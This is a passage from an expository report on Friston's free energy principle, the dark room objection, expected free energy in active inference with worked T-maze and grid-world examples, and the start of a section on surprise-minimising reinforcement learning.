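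If we already know that an agent wants what u measures, however, the equivalence guarantees that its efforts will shorten the description of the world in the code for P. It does not follow that the agent wants a short description. Suppose a builder wants a house, but her site is still a heap of rubble. Switching to a code that gives rubble the shortest description would make the description of her site very short, but it would not give her anything she wants. An agent that wanted short descriptions for their own sake would welcome the new code and might stop building. The theorem holds the code fixed, so it cannot be used to distinguish the builder from this agent.

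Choices between gambles can distinguish some of the other possibilities. Suppose an agent can have either the middle of the three states for certain or a random draw from all three. If it only maximises expected utility, it is indifferent. If it also wants a predictable world, it takes the certain state, and if it wants the world to match P, it takes the draw. An observer who was free to redefine the outcomes could fit some utility function to either preference. But if the outcomes and their utilities are fixed in advance, a consistent preference for one offer would be evidence that the agent cares about entropy or about matching P in a way that the utilities of the three states don't capture.

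## The dark room objection to surprise minimisation

Writing a utility function as a code length does not show that any real creature cares about surprise. Karl Friston's free energy principle is the much bolder claim that all living things act to keep their surprise low. A creature survives only while its temperature, blood sugar and other vital quantities stay within narrow limits. Creatures of its kind spend nearly all their lives within those limits, so readings outside them are improbable and therefore surprising. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present this claim and the best-known objection to it as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). All three think there is something right in the idea, but they disagree about how much it explains.

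Free energy is an upper bound on surprise. An organism can calculate it from its own predictions and sensations, and can limit its surprise by lowering the bound. Under simplifying assumptions, free energy is a weighted sum of prediction errors. Surprise in this sense is different from the feeling of surprise. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, illustrates the difference with Clark's example of an elephant smuggled on stage during a magic show, which astonishes the audience even though such things are fairly probable at magic shows.

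### The argument

A creature that acts to avoid surprise should apparently find a dark, silent room where nothing happens, and stay there. In premises, the objection runs as follows:

1. Everything an organism does, it does to minimise surprise.
2. An organism that acts only to minimise surprise goes wherever its input will surprise it least, and stays there.
3. An organism's input surprises it least in a dark, unchanging room.
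4. Organisms do not go to dark rooms and stay there.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 together imply that organisms settle in dark rooms. Premise 4 is true of most animals, and an animal that did settle there would starve. At least one of the first three premises must therefore be false, and the critics reject premise 1.

Anyone in the room would eventually need to eat, but this doesn't refute premise 3, because hunger in a dark room is highly predictable. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes Colin Klein's description of how it would go: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". A creature that only wants to predict its input has no reason to prevent this.

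Curiosity offers a way to deny premise 2. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an organism concerned with surprise over the long run will leave the room to learn about the world, accepting more surprise now in exchange for better predictions later. In their formal version, the organism minimises expected free energy, which includes a reward for information. This would explain a good deal of exploration. It explains less well why someone rereads a favourite poem, or why a terminally ill patient finally takes an exciting trip, two cases that Sun and Firestone raise in a later letter. Neither person would gain much in future prediction. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail.

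### Surprise depends on the model

Friston replies by denying premise 3. The input from a dark room has low entropy because it never varies, but how surprising it is depends on the model that predicts it. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty is surprised even though very little is happening. Friston distinguishes the entropy of the sensations, H(s), from their average surprise under the model, H(s | m). In this report's terms, the second is a cross-entropy with the animal's model as the forecast.

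For example, suppose an animal sees four scenes equally often in a meadow and only darkness in a dark room. An animal adapted to the meadow assigns a probability of 1/16 to darkness at any moment and 15/64 to each meadow scene. An animal adapted to a cave assigns 15/16 to darkness and 1/64 to each meadow scene.

| Place | Entropy of the input | Average surprise, meadow animal | Average surprise, cave animal |
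|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 bits | 4 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Meadow | 2 bits | 2.09 bits | 6 bits |

The meadow animal lowers its surprise by leaving the dark room, even though the meadow is less regular, while the cave animal does so by going in. Some real species are like the cave animal, and Friston mentions troglophiles, which evolved to live in caves. Premise 4 is false of them, so on his view they confirm the theory. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the whole problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means.

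This reply explains why the animal leaves the dark room, but not why it keeps moving afterwards. If the model gives each scene a fixed probability, an animal that found one corner of the meadow slightly more probable than the rest would minimise its surprise by staring at that corner forever. Friston's model therefore has to predict changes as well as scenes. He says that animals which evolved in an inconstant world have models that "embody itinerant wandering". An animal that expects to keep moving will be surprised if it stands still, but the theorist has now built the wandering into the model.

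### Who chooses the expectations?

Thornton thinks this leaves the theory with an awkward choice. If agents don't interpret their input and go by the frequencies of raw sensations, the theory is definite but implies that they will seek out dark rooms. If they may interpret it in any way at all, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the theory seems to be true by definition.

He imagines four surprise-minimising robots that film football matches. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. One robot assumes that colours come from light falling on solid objects, and crashes into a barrier trying to see the blob's edge more sharply. Another relies on the statistics of the image, finds blobs unsurprising, and does nothing. A third expects neighbouring pixels to differ and wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. The last understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the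 pitch, and flees. Knowing only that the robots minimise surprise would not have let anyone predict what any of them would do.

Friston answers that evolution or a designer constrains the choice of model. Of all the possible models for a given environment, one has the lowest average free energy, and selection will favour it. Clark is not persuaded that each environment has one best inhabitant, because a wood supports many species that live in different ways.

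Another difficulty is that if selection favoured low surprise and could change both the animal and its surroundings, it ought to turn meadow animals into cave animals. In the table, the cave animal in its cave has an average surprise of 0.09 bits, against 2.09 for the meadow animal in its meadow. Friston can reply that he compares models within one environment, and that he assigns a high average to a creature that keeps its surprise low only briefly, so a starved animal scores badly however dull its room was. But then survival explains why the animal expects meadows, and average surprise is just another measure of how well it survived.

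Friston grants that it is a tautology to say that "agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently", and compares it to the tautology in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. He thinks the free energy principle also explains how organisms stay in unsurprising states, which is by inferring the causes of their sensations. He likens the principle to that of least action in physics, which gives a planet's path only once a physicist supplies the masses and forces. A biologist similarly has to supply the animal's expectations.

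Sims argues that "the dark room problem" covers several problems. His "negative problem" is that surprise minimisation seems to imply that organisms should avoid all stimulation. Friston's distinction between entropy and model-relative surprise deals with this. The "positive problem" is to explain why animals explore and play as they do. Theorists usually answer it by appealing to expectations that evolution has built in, which raises the "problem of triviality", the worry that such a theory no longer has any empirical content.

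How serious these problems are depends on how much the theory is meant to explain. Defenders who think surprise minimisation explains only some of what the brain does can deny premise 1 and attribute the rest of motivation to other processes, but the theory then loses much of the unity it promised. If they apply it to all living things instead, they can say that evolution supplies the expectations, but they must then explain how organisms without brains minimise surprise.

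### Expectations that fit any behaviour

Sun and Firestone accept that self-prediction would make the agent leave the dark room. If people predict that they do not linger in dark rooms, lingering there produces prediction error. But they object that this kind of explanation is too easy to give. One could equally say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds. They argue that such explanations are either false, because people make no such predictions, or trivially true, because one could say the same of any behaviour.

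They compare this to an argument between the behaviourist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and Chomsky pointed out that children imitate the sounds of cars and aeroplanes when nobody rewards them. Skinner replied that the children reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" then explains nothing, since it accompanies whatever anyone does.

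The conversion from utilities to code lengths shows that the worry is justified. Whatever an animal consistently chooses, a theorist can write down expectations under which that choice minimises surprise. Those expectations explain the behaviour only if there is separate evidence for them, which there sometimes is. For example, Friston counts an eye's sensitivity to certain wavelengths as an assumption about the light it will receive, and a physiologist can measure that sensitivity without watching where the animal goes.

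Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that the expectations are not arbitrary. Organisms make optimistic predictions, such as an expectation of adequate blood sugar that persists through a famine. The brain also gives each prediction and each signal a "precision", a measure of its reliability, and these precisions determine whether the organism acts or revises its prediction.

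Suppose a woman predicts a hunger level of 0 while her body signals 10, and her brain averages the two in proportion to their precision. If the prediction has 99 times the precision of the signal, the average is 0.1. Nearly all the error remains, and she can remove it only by eating. If the signal has 99 times the precision of the prediction, the average is 9.9. She concludes that she is hungry, and the error almost disappears without her eating. On this account, a hunger striker has temporarily given her political expectations more precision than her bodily ones.

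As evidence, Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebo studies, in which the effects of expecting pain relief reach as far as the spinal cord and vary with the patient's confidence. This shows that expectations can change what happens in the body, but not that wanting relief is the same as expecting it, since a patient who has given up hope still wants relief.

They also accuse ordinary psychology of circularity, because it explains charity by a desire to be charitable. That is fair if the only evidence for the desire is the donation. But a desire to *look* generous predicts smaller gifts when nobody is watching, so that explanation could be shown to be wrong. A posited expectation could be tested in the same way. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that once a researcher has specified the organism, its niche and its initial expectations, its behaviour must follow from the attempt to minimise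 long-term error. The researcher then has to specify these before the behaviour they are meant to explain.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), respond by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" that meets all the occupant's bodily needs, with a drip for fluids and a thermostat. Most people would still want to leave, so expectations about the body are not enough to explain their behaviour. The theorist has to add optimistic expectations about friends, hikes and so on. But an optimistic prediction is roughly a prediction that what one wants will happen, so its content depends on the person's desires. An ascetic may be optimistic about solitary meditation, and someone else about a feast. Sun and Firestone conclude that the theorist has covertly reintroduced desires.

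Some defenders of the free energy principle also object to this use of "optimism". *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that a creature that expects to sit in the dark would be just as "optimistic" in seeking out a dark room. The paper prefers its own account of optimism, and dismisses the dark room objection because whether dark rooms are characteristic of a creature depends on its model. This reply does not refer to wanting, but it does not specify which model a person has.

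### Klein's two arguments

*What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) argues that existing proposals for using predictions to solve the dark room problem are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. The hungry man in the dark room illustrates the first failing, since he predicts everything correctly but still dies. Trying to repair the theory with more detailed predictions risks the second. Junker and colleagues explain that an agent with no separate representation of value needs long lists of predictions about what it will do under each combination of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have 1,048,576 combinations, whereas an agent that could give each condition a value and add the values up would need only twenty numbers.

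Klein allows that the free energy principle might escape both failings, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false. Such a model can still be useful, as a frictionless plane is in physics. But it gives no reason to expect a single drive for low surprise in the brain, just as physics gives no reason to expect a real frictionless plane. Klein concludes, optimistically, that real organisms may have many kinds of motivational states, some dependent on the body and its surroundings, whose overall effect is consistent with the principle.

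Klein (2020) returns to the point in an unpublished note, *Predictive Processing*, arguing that describing a phenomenon precisely in mathematics does not show that one has found its mechanism. Brains have limited space, energy and time, and a person facing an approaching lion cannot wait for a long series of errors to correct a bad guess. These constraints may favour some other mechanism even where prediction error fits the behaviour.

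Klein's chapter *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) uses thirst and contaminated water to argue that a prediction that drives action must be both stubborn and revisable. Suppose a woman updates her prediction that she drinks when thirsty by the rule used earlier for coins, which gives a probability of (n + 1)/(t + 2) after n drinks on t occasions of thirst. After she has been thirsty 98 times and drunk every time, she is 99% confident that she will drink the next time. She is then stranded without water and is thirsty another 100 times. Her confidence falls to 49.5%, so the prediction drives her much less strongly to find water just when she most needs it.

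She could stop the hundred dry occasions from weakening her prediction that she will drink by giving it such high precision that no error would revise it, but then a warning that the tap water is contaminated would not revise it either. Her motive to drink should weaken in response to the warning, which contains no record of her drinking, but not in response to the dry occasions, which are strong evidence about how often she drinks.

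An obvious repair is to make a more general prediction resistant to revision, perhaps that she stays healthy, and let her derive the rest. When she learns about the water, she infers that a healthy person would not drink it and revises only her prediction about the tap, so she needs no endless list of exceptions. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, develop a response of this kind, in which certain prioritised "first priors" account for the motivating role of desire. But the prediction about health now does what a desire for health would do. It stays fixed when she is ill, motivates her to get better, and combines with beliefs about the means to produce particular actions. Someone on a hunger strike sets even this prediction aside, so something must also determine when that happens. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that habit and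 social learning change the prediction's precision. The part of Klein's challenge that remains open is whether they can do so without tracking what the person values.

### Clark's reduction of desire to prediction

In *Beyond desire?*, Clark (2020) accepts that a single kind of state can serve as both prediction and desire, and considers this a strength of the theory. As Junker and colleagues report his view, desires are "varying forms and time-scales of prediction". Many are counterfactual predictions about what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way, and their precision determines how strongly they motivate it.

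The difference in time-scale solves a problem in the hunger example. On the simple averaging model, the woman was moved to eat only if she estimated her hunger at 0.1, so she had to believe she was nearly full. But a person looking for food should know that she is hungry. If her prediction of a full stomach is about the next hour, she can make it while accurately believing that her stomach is empty now.

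However, people also confidently predict things they do not want to happen. Sun and Firestone describe someone who predicts that she will drink too much on a night out, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to watch her. If confident predictions generally drove action, hers would make her drink more, and her friends, who now expect it too, would encourage her. Likewise, someone who expects a stock-market crash does not try to cause one.

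Clark and his colleagues could answer that only some predictions engage the muscles, mainly precise ones about the position and movement of the body. The prediction of a drunken evening would then be an ordinary forecast, while those that guide her to leave her cash at home would produce action. This answer is coherent, but it separates predictions that a person acts to fulfil from predictions that she merely holds. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* argues for keeping such a distinction, between states that track what is probable and states that track what is valuable to the agent. Clark may be right that the brain builds both from the same material, but how confident she is that she will drink too much does not determine whether she wants to.

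Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the problem with a simulated agent and traced the paradox mainly to the assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world. An agent whose model accurately describes a dark room has nothing to correct there. A thermostat shows how an inaccurate expectation can be useful. If its setting of 20 degrees were a forecast, the setting should change to 15 in a room at 15 degrees. Instead, the setting stays at 20 and the thermostat heats the room to match it, so the expectation works well as a goal despite being a poor belief.

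The meadow animal and the cave animal follow the same rule and go to opposite places, so what each of them seeks must come from its expectations. The rule also matters, because expecting food doesn't make an animal act unless some mechanism turns the mismatch into action, but that mechanism would serve any goal equally well. Clark himself writes in *A nice surprise?* (Clark, 2018) that explaining human curiosity requires going beyond simple imperatives like minimising long-term prediction error, to the structure that evolution gives a species and to cultural practices.

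The animal might still want low surprise for its own sake and seek the meadow only as a means to it. Suppose a pill made a thirsty woman expect to be thirsty, so that her dry throat no longer produced any prediction error. If low surprise were all she wanted, the pill would serve as well as water and might be easier to get. Most people would ask for the water. A defender of the theory can add that she also expects not to take such pills, but then that expectation explains why she refuses, not the aim of minimising surprise.

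## Expected free energy and the preference distribution

In the dark room debate, a single prediction had to both describe what an animal would sense and make it act. Later versions of active inference use a separate distribution for each purpose. A model predicts what each available plan would lead to, and a preference distribution gives high probability to the outcomes the agent is supposed to reach. The agent ranks plans by a score called expected free energy, where lower is better. Junker and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 paper by Friston and several co-workers.

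In this form, active inference is a method of planning. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly, only observations that depend on it. For each plan, or "policy" (a sequence of actions), the agent predicts which states and observations would follow and computes the score. It then gives the plan a probability that falls as the score rises, so it treats its own future actions as something to infer. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) describes this as reversing the usual question, because the agent supposes that it has achieved its goals and asks which actions most probably led there.

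### Scoring a plan

Let W be the distribution of observations that the agent predicts under a plan, and let P be its preference distribution. The expected free energy of the plan is

G = KL(W, P) + ambiguity

The KL divergence, called "risk" in the literature, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the entropy of an observation given the state, averaged over the states the plan might lead to. A faulty thermometer adds ambiguity because it may give many different readings at the same temperature. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares avoiding ambiguity to the streetlight effect, in which someone who loses their keys at night searches first under a lamp, where they can see whether the keys are there.

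The same score has a second form:

G = −(extrinsic value + information gain)

Extrinsic value is Σ w(o) log p(o), the average log-probability of the predicted observations under P. Information gain is the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about the state after an observation and its beliefs before, averaged over the observations it might make. It equals H(W) minus the ambiguity. For example, radio static has high entropy, but it would be just as unpredictable to someone who knew everything about the broadcast, so listening to it provides no information.

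The two forms agree because extrinsic value is minus the cross-entropy CE(W, P), and CE(W, P) = H(W) + KL(W, P). The KL term is the risk, and H(W) minus the information gain is the ambiguity, so subtracting the information gain from the cross-entropy leaves risk plus ambiguity. An agent that minimised risk alone would be the matching agent discussed earlier, which has a bonus for unpredictable outcomes. The ambiguity term removes the part of this bonus that comes from noise, leaving a bonus for information.

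The agreement depends on stating the preferences over observations, but some versions state them over hidden states. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), prove that risk over states plus ambiguity is only an upper bound on the score above, provided the two sets of preferences are compatible, which they may not be. In one of their examples, each of two states produces its matching observation 60% of the time, and a designer wants the agent to prefer the first observation with probability 0.8. No distribution over the states can make that observation more than 60% probable, and solving the equations gives the states "probabilities" of 2 and −1. Champion and colleagues accept that programs using either version work, but warn against assuming that the scores mean the same thing.

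Extrinsic value is expected utility when the utility of an observation is log p(o). Wentworth used this equivalence for code lengths, and Da Costa and colleagues rely on it too. In practice, designers usually go the other way, starting with a utility or reward u(o) for each outcome and making p(o) proportional to exp(α u(o)). Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that specifying the preference distribution effectively amounts to designing a reward function, the score that a reinforcement learning system learns to maximise. They add that larger applications often take the reward from an existing benchmark and include it among the observations, with high rewards marked as preferred.

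### A rat in a T-maze

Suppose a rat stands at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm has a food dispenser, and the rat thinks it is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The dispenser sometimes fails, so the rat finds food there on only 90% of visits. It finds a stray pellet in the other arm on 10% of visits. A cue behind the rat always points to the arm with the dispenser.

The rat might observe food, an empty arm, a cue pointing left or a cue pointing right. Its designer assigns a utility of 2 to food, 1 to either cue and 0 to an empty arm. The preference distribution, again computed with powers of 2, gives a probability of 4/9 to food, 2/9 to each cue and 1/9 to an empty arm. The table shows the scores for the rat's first move in bits.

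| First move | Extrinsic value | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guess an arm | −2.170 | 0.531 | 1.170 | 0.469 | 1.639 |
| read the cue | −2.170 | 1 | 1.170 | 0 | 1.170 |

The rat reads the cue rather than guessing an arm. Both moves have the same extrinsic value, so their scores differ only in information gain, by 0.469 bits. In the other form of the score, the risks are equal and the difference comes from the ambiguity. The rat also learns something about where the food is by guessing an arm, but less than it learns from the cue, because the dispenser sometimes fails.

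Once the cue has pointed left, the rat has nothing more to learn about the location. Entering the left arm now scores 1.370 and reading the cue again scores 2.170. Lower scores are better, so the rat goes for the food.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser might also read the cue if it plans both moves together. Reading the cue and then following it has an expected utility of 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. If the rat guesses first, it can return to the same arm after finding food and switch after finding none. If each visit is a fresh draw, the second visit then yields food 82% of the time, so the total is 1 + 1.64 = 2.64. Reading the cue first is better even without a term for information, because the cue helps the rat find food.

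The two kinds of rat behave differently when only one move remains. Guessing and reading the cue both have an expected utility of 1, so the rat that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. The rat that minimises expected free energy still reads the cue, although it can no longer use what it learns, and would do so even if the designer lowered the cue's utility to 0.6. Its formula therefore gives information a value beyond its usefulness for getting food.

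How much the agent values information depends on the unit of utility. If the utilities of food, the cue and an empty arm were 20, 6 and 0 instead of 2, 0.6 and 0, the rat would spend its last move guessing instead of visiting the cue, because it would give up ten times as much utility for the same information gain of at most one bit. This change of unit makes the agent less curious, so a designer who sets α decides how much utility from other outcomes the agent will give up for information.

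### Four ways to specify a goal

Torresan and colleagues tested how much the preference distribution matters when the planning method stays the same. They placed simulated agents in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and gave them the bottom right corner as a goal. The agents could see which square they were on but had to learn what each action did. Each episode had five time steps, allowing four moves. With four possible actions per move, an agent had 256 plans to consider. Only six led to the goal, each combining two moves down with two to the right.

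The experiment varied the preferences in two ways. "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while "soft" ones spread it over several squares according to their distance from the target. Some agents had a single preference distribution, centred on the final corner, for every time step. Others had a different distribution at each step, which marked out a route of intermediate goals, a method called goal shaping. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

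| Preferences | Success in reaching the corner |
|---|---|
| hard, with intermediate goals | all ten agents from episode 8 onwards |
| soft, with intermediate goals | slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| soft, final goal only | a sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |
| hard, final goal only | a smaller drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |

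Without intermediate goals, the soft agents reached the goal slightly more often overall (15% of the time) than the hard agents (14.2%). These figures appear to be shares of all time steps, which would explain why they are lower than the success rates in the table. An agent starting in the opposite corner can reach the goal only on the fifth step, so the highest possible share would be 20%.

The agents with intermediate goals performed better because the designers had written their own knowledge of a good route into the preferences. But these agents learned less about their surroundings, since they settled on one route and had little reason to find out what other actions did. The agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six routes, which Torresan and colleagues suggest might help if something blocked a path.

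Oddly, the experiment's agents that had only a final goal came to give better scores to some plans that missed the corner than to plans that reached it. This happened because risk compares two whole distributions, so a confident prediction of the wrong square is very far from a preference for the corner, while a vague prediction is closer.

For example, suppose the preference distribution gives the corner a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A familiar plan that succeeds spends its first three moves on other squares, with a risk of 6.644 bits each, and reaches the corner on the fourth, with a risk of 0.120 bits, for a total of 20.1 bits. Now suppose the agent considers all nine squares equally likely after every move of an untried plan. Each of the four moves has a risk of 2.749 bits, for a total of 11.0 bits, so the agent rates the untried plan much more highly.

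Extrinsic value alone would give the opposite ranking, with −20.1 bits for the successful plan and −23.7 for the unknown one. The unknown plan ranks higher only because the agent's uncertainty about where it would end up counts in the plan's favour. Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the terms in their formula that explicitly reward learning about the effects of actions. This drive did limited harm in practice because, at each step, the agents added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended each action and took the action with the highest total, rather than following the best-scoring plan.

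### Where the information term comes from

Defenders of active inference often say that curiosity follows from minimising free energy, whereas engineers add exploration bonuses by hand. Millidge and colleagues set out the usual argument. If an organism always minimises free energy, it must expect its future plans to do so too, since otherwise it would choose plans that raised free energy. The organism doesn't know its future observations, so it has to average over them. Defenders then take this average to be the expected free energy.

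Millidge and colleagues object to the last step. They construct a "free energy of the future" that, like ordinary free energy, is an upper bound on surprise and has the same mathematical form. Expected free energy is this quantity minus the information gain. When the agent's inferences are accurate, expected free energy lies below the expected surprise, so lowering it need not lower the surprise. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is there "by construction", though they don't dispute that it is useful.

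They also argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because information gain adds to a total that the agent minimises. The T-maze suggests a slightly weaker conclusion. If the rat infers the state exactly and its preferences enter the model as they did before, the free energy of the future equals the expected surprise under P, which is 2.170 bits for both moves. The formula still penalises information, but an equal and opposite change in the other term cancels the penalty. The rat is therefore indifferent between guessing and looking, and prefers to look only if the information gain is subtracted.

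As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues propose the KL divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires, taken over states and observations together. It contains the same information term as expected free energy, and an agent minimizing it simply tries to make what will happen resemble what it wants to happen. They suggest that many existing agents could switch to it easily. However, it adds a bonus for noisy observations, and in the T-maze this bonus exactly offsets the benefit of the cue. Both moves score 1.170 bits, so this rat also has no preference for looking at the cue.

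Proponents have offered other derivations. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) had already argued that, for systems that settle into a steady pattern, expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of the system's own future state. This surprise differs from the surprise of observations under a designer's preferences, so the argument does not directly contradict Millidge and colleagues' result.

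Da Costa and colleagues begin with what they call precise agents, whose responses are completely determined by the history of their environment. They argue that people are precise agents because human behaviour takes place at a scale where classical physics applies. For such an agent, they show that the probability of a course of action a is fixed by its expected free energy:

−log Pr(a) = expected free energy of a

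Suppose there are finitely many possibilities, and let s be the complete path that the environment takes. Since s determines what the agent does and observes, the joint probability of s and the observations is Pr(s). If s leads to action a, the probability of s given a is Pr(s)/Pr(a). Dividing this by Pr(s) gives 1/Pr(a), whose logarithm is −log Pr(a). In this derivation, expected free energy is the average of that logarithm, so the equation holds.

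The proof requires Pr(s) to be the actual probability of each path, given what has happened so far. Da Costa and colleagues interpret this distribution as the agent's preferences. Ortega and Braun took the same step when they tied reward to probability, and it has the same weakness here. The equation is correct, but it does not show that an agent with independently specified preferences, such as the rat with its utilities for food and cues, must choose by expected free energy. Da Costa and colleagues also state that they are not considering the agent's mental representations.

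Champion and colleagues discuss another reply, which Friston and several co-authors published in 2023. It derives the various forms of expected free energy for systems with almost no random fluctuations, where observations reveal states with little loss of information. The ambiguity term is redundant for such a system, but Friston and his co-authors keep it in applications so that an agent will seek out unambiguous situations. Champion and colleagues think this derivation links free energy to expected free energy in a well-behaved case but leaves the general case open.

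If the maze's dispenser worked perfectly, guessing an arm would reveal the food's location as well as the cue does, and both moves would have zero ambiguity and a score of 1.170 bits. So the rat preferred to look only because the arms were noisy, and the well-behaved case excludes that noise. A scientist who says that animals seek information because they minimise expected free energy therefore still needs evidence from animals that the information term belongs in the formula.

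### Keeping beliefs and preferences apart

Expected free energy changes what predictive processing implies about desire. Junker and colleagues distinguish two versions of the theory. In optimistic predictive processing, the version at issue in the dark room debate, an agent acts because it stubbornly predicts good outcomes and changes the world to match. They cite a 2009 simulation in which Friston and two colleagues showed an agent the correct sequence of movements before letting it act. The agent learned to expect success and then acted to fulfill that expectation.

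In preference predictive processing, the agent compares the outcomes it expects from each plan with the outcomes it prefers. In standard programs, table A gives the observations to expect in each state, table B describes how actions change the state, and table C lists the preferred outcomes.

Junker and colleagues imagine an agent whose table C favours seeing red over blue. It explores its surroundings, finds only blue, and updates table A until it correctly expects to see blue everywhere. Table C does not change, so the agent believes it lives in a blue world but still prefers a red one. An optimistic agent in the same position would have to keep predicting red against all the evidence or give up its only reason to look for red.

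They argue that the entries in table C function like desires, since they guide the choice of plans and do not change merely because the agent learns more about its environment. Tables A and C differ in direction of fit, because a mismatch with A is a reason to correct the table, while a mismatch with C is a reason to act. Unlike the preference distribution in Wentworth's theorem, table C is part of the working agent, and changing its entries would change what the agent tries to do.

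Some proponents reject this description. In a 2022 textbook, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston say that preferring a plan is just believing that one will carry it out. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" is a technical term here for any probability distribution over states. Calling table C a belief in this sense does not determine its direction of fit, which depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

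Separating preferences from predictions also helps when preferences conflict. Suppose a dieter sees a cake. An optimistic agent has to keep predicting that it will not eat the cake. A preference agent can recognise that eating it would satisfy a desire for rich food and still give more weight to a plan that follows the diet.

The information term may also be similar to a desire. Junker and colleagues explain information-seeking by beliefs about how much uncertainty would remain after each plan. But on the Humean theory, believing that a cue is informative would not motivate the rat unless it also wanted information or something information could bring. The rat reads the cue on its last move because the scoring rule counts information in favour of a plan. This preference is not in table C, so editing the table would not remove it. It disposes the rat to seek information in whatever way it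 expects to work, though a theorist could call it a feature of the planning method rather than a desire.

### Parsimony or completeness

If preferences are separate from beliefs, their origin needs an explanation. In most simulations, the designer sets them. Junker and colleagues examine an alternative from Noor Sajid and colleagues (2021), in which agents learn table C by the same Bayesian rule they use to learn about the world. An agent first explores, then comes to prefer whatever it observes most often.

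Junker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a visitor to an Italian village that has one restaurant. The visitor orders at random and keeps a tally. By chance, spaghetti comes up slightly more often than other dishes, so the visitor starts to favour it, which raises its count further. Eventually the visitor concludes that they are the kind of creature that enjoys spaghetti and orders nothing else. The taste of the spaghetti never affects the outcome. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge a similar result in their simulations, where agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to prefer the obstacles.

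Real preferences can change after one bite of a food, and some, such as an aversion to pain, may not need to be learned. A creature can also want something different from what it expects every evening. If the same evidence updates tables A and C by the same rule, expectations and preferences will tend to converge, so storing them separately achieves little.

Junker and colleagues therefore present a choice between parsimony and completeness. A parsimonious version of the theory has a single kind of belief-like state and one rule for updating it, but will have trouble explaining how people learn what is worth wanting. A version that aims for completeness adds preferences that change according to a different rule, and so resembles reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory, which already represent value separately from probability. A defender of parsimony could hope to find a single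 rule that makes beliefs and preferences respond differently to the same evidence, but the rule that Sajid and colleagues tried does not do this.

Some defenders of the free energy principle would reject the choice because they think the principle eliminates desires. On this view, which philosophers call the "desert landscape", there are no goals or rewards as such, only systems that persist by appearing to model and predict their surroundings. Andy Clark described this view but resisted it, while Friston has at least sometimes endorsed it.

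Junker and colleagues' answer depends on what the principle asserts. It might mean only that an observer can describe every persisting system *as if* it minimised free energy. That description would apply to rocks and oil drops as well as people, and it would not restrict the mechanisms inside them, so a person's could include desires. Similarly, an accountant can describe every purchase as a change in a bank balance without implying that the buyer didn't want the item.

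The principle might instead be the claim that living things persist because a mechanism inside them actually minimises free energy. Eliminating desires would still require a second premise, that no such mechanism can include them. Junker and colleagues state this premise only as a condition for elimination and do not try to refute it directly, but they point out that several researchers, including Ryan Smith and colleagues (2022), have identified desire-like terms in the formula for expected free energy. The agent in the blue world also counts against the premise, since it runs on the mathematics of active inference and has a state that makes it look for red.

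This reply is weaker than it may seem, because expected free energy and free energy are different quantities. Junker and colleagues themselves note that one can use expected free energy in a model without accepting the free energy principle. An eliminativist could therefore say that a programmer's ability to build the agent in the blue world doesn't establish what evolution produced. But then the argument against desires needs evidence about brains, for instance that they contain nothing that works like table C, and the free energy principle cannot supply that evidence.

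## Learners driven only towards predictable input

The rat in the T-maze went for food because its designer had given food a high probability in its preference distribution. In several experiments, researchers have left that distribution out and made predictable input the main or only thing that shaped a learner's behaviour. According to the dark room objection, such a learner should find somewhere quiet and stay there. Some of the learners in these experiments did so, but others learned to play Tetris.

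### A reward for familiar states

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which policy (here, a rule for choosing actions) earns the most reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, asked whether a "motive of preserving order" could lead such a program to useful behaviour when nobody rewards it for a task. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. Each step of an episode, meaning one run of a game or simulation, goes as follows:

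1. The agent acts, and the environment moves to a new state s.
2. The agent receives the reward log p(s), where p is a probability distribution fitted to the states it has already visited in this episode.
3. The program adds s to its record and fits p again.
4. The policy receives the new state, the parameters of p and the number of steps so far, and chooses the next action.

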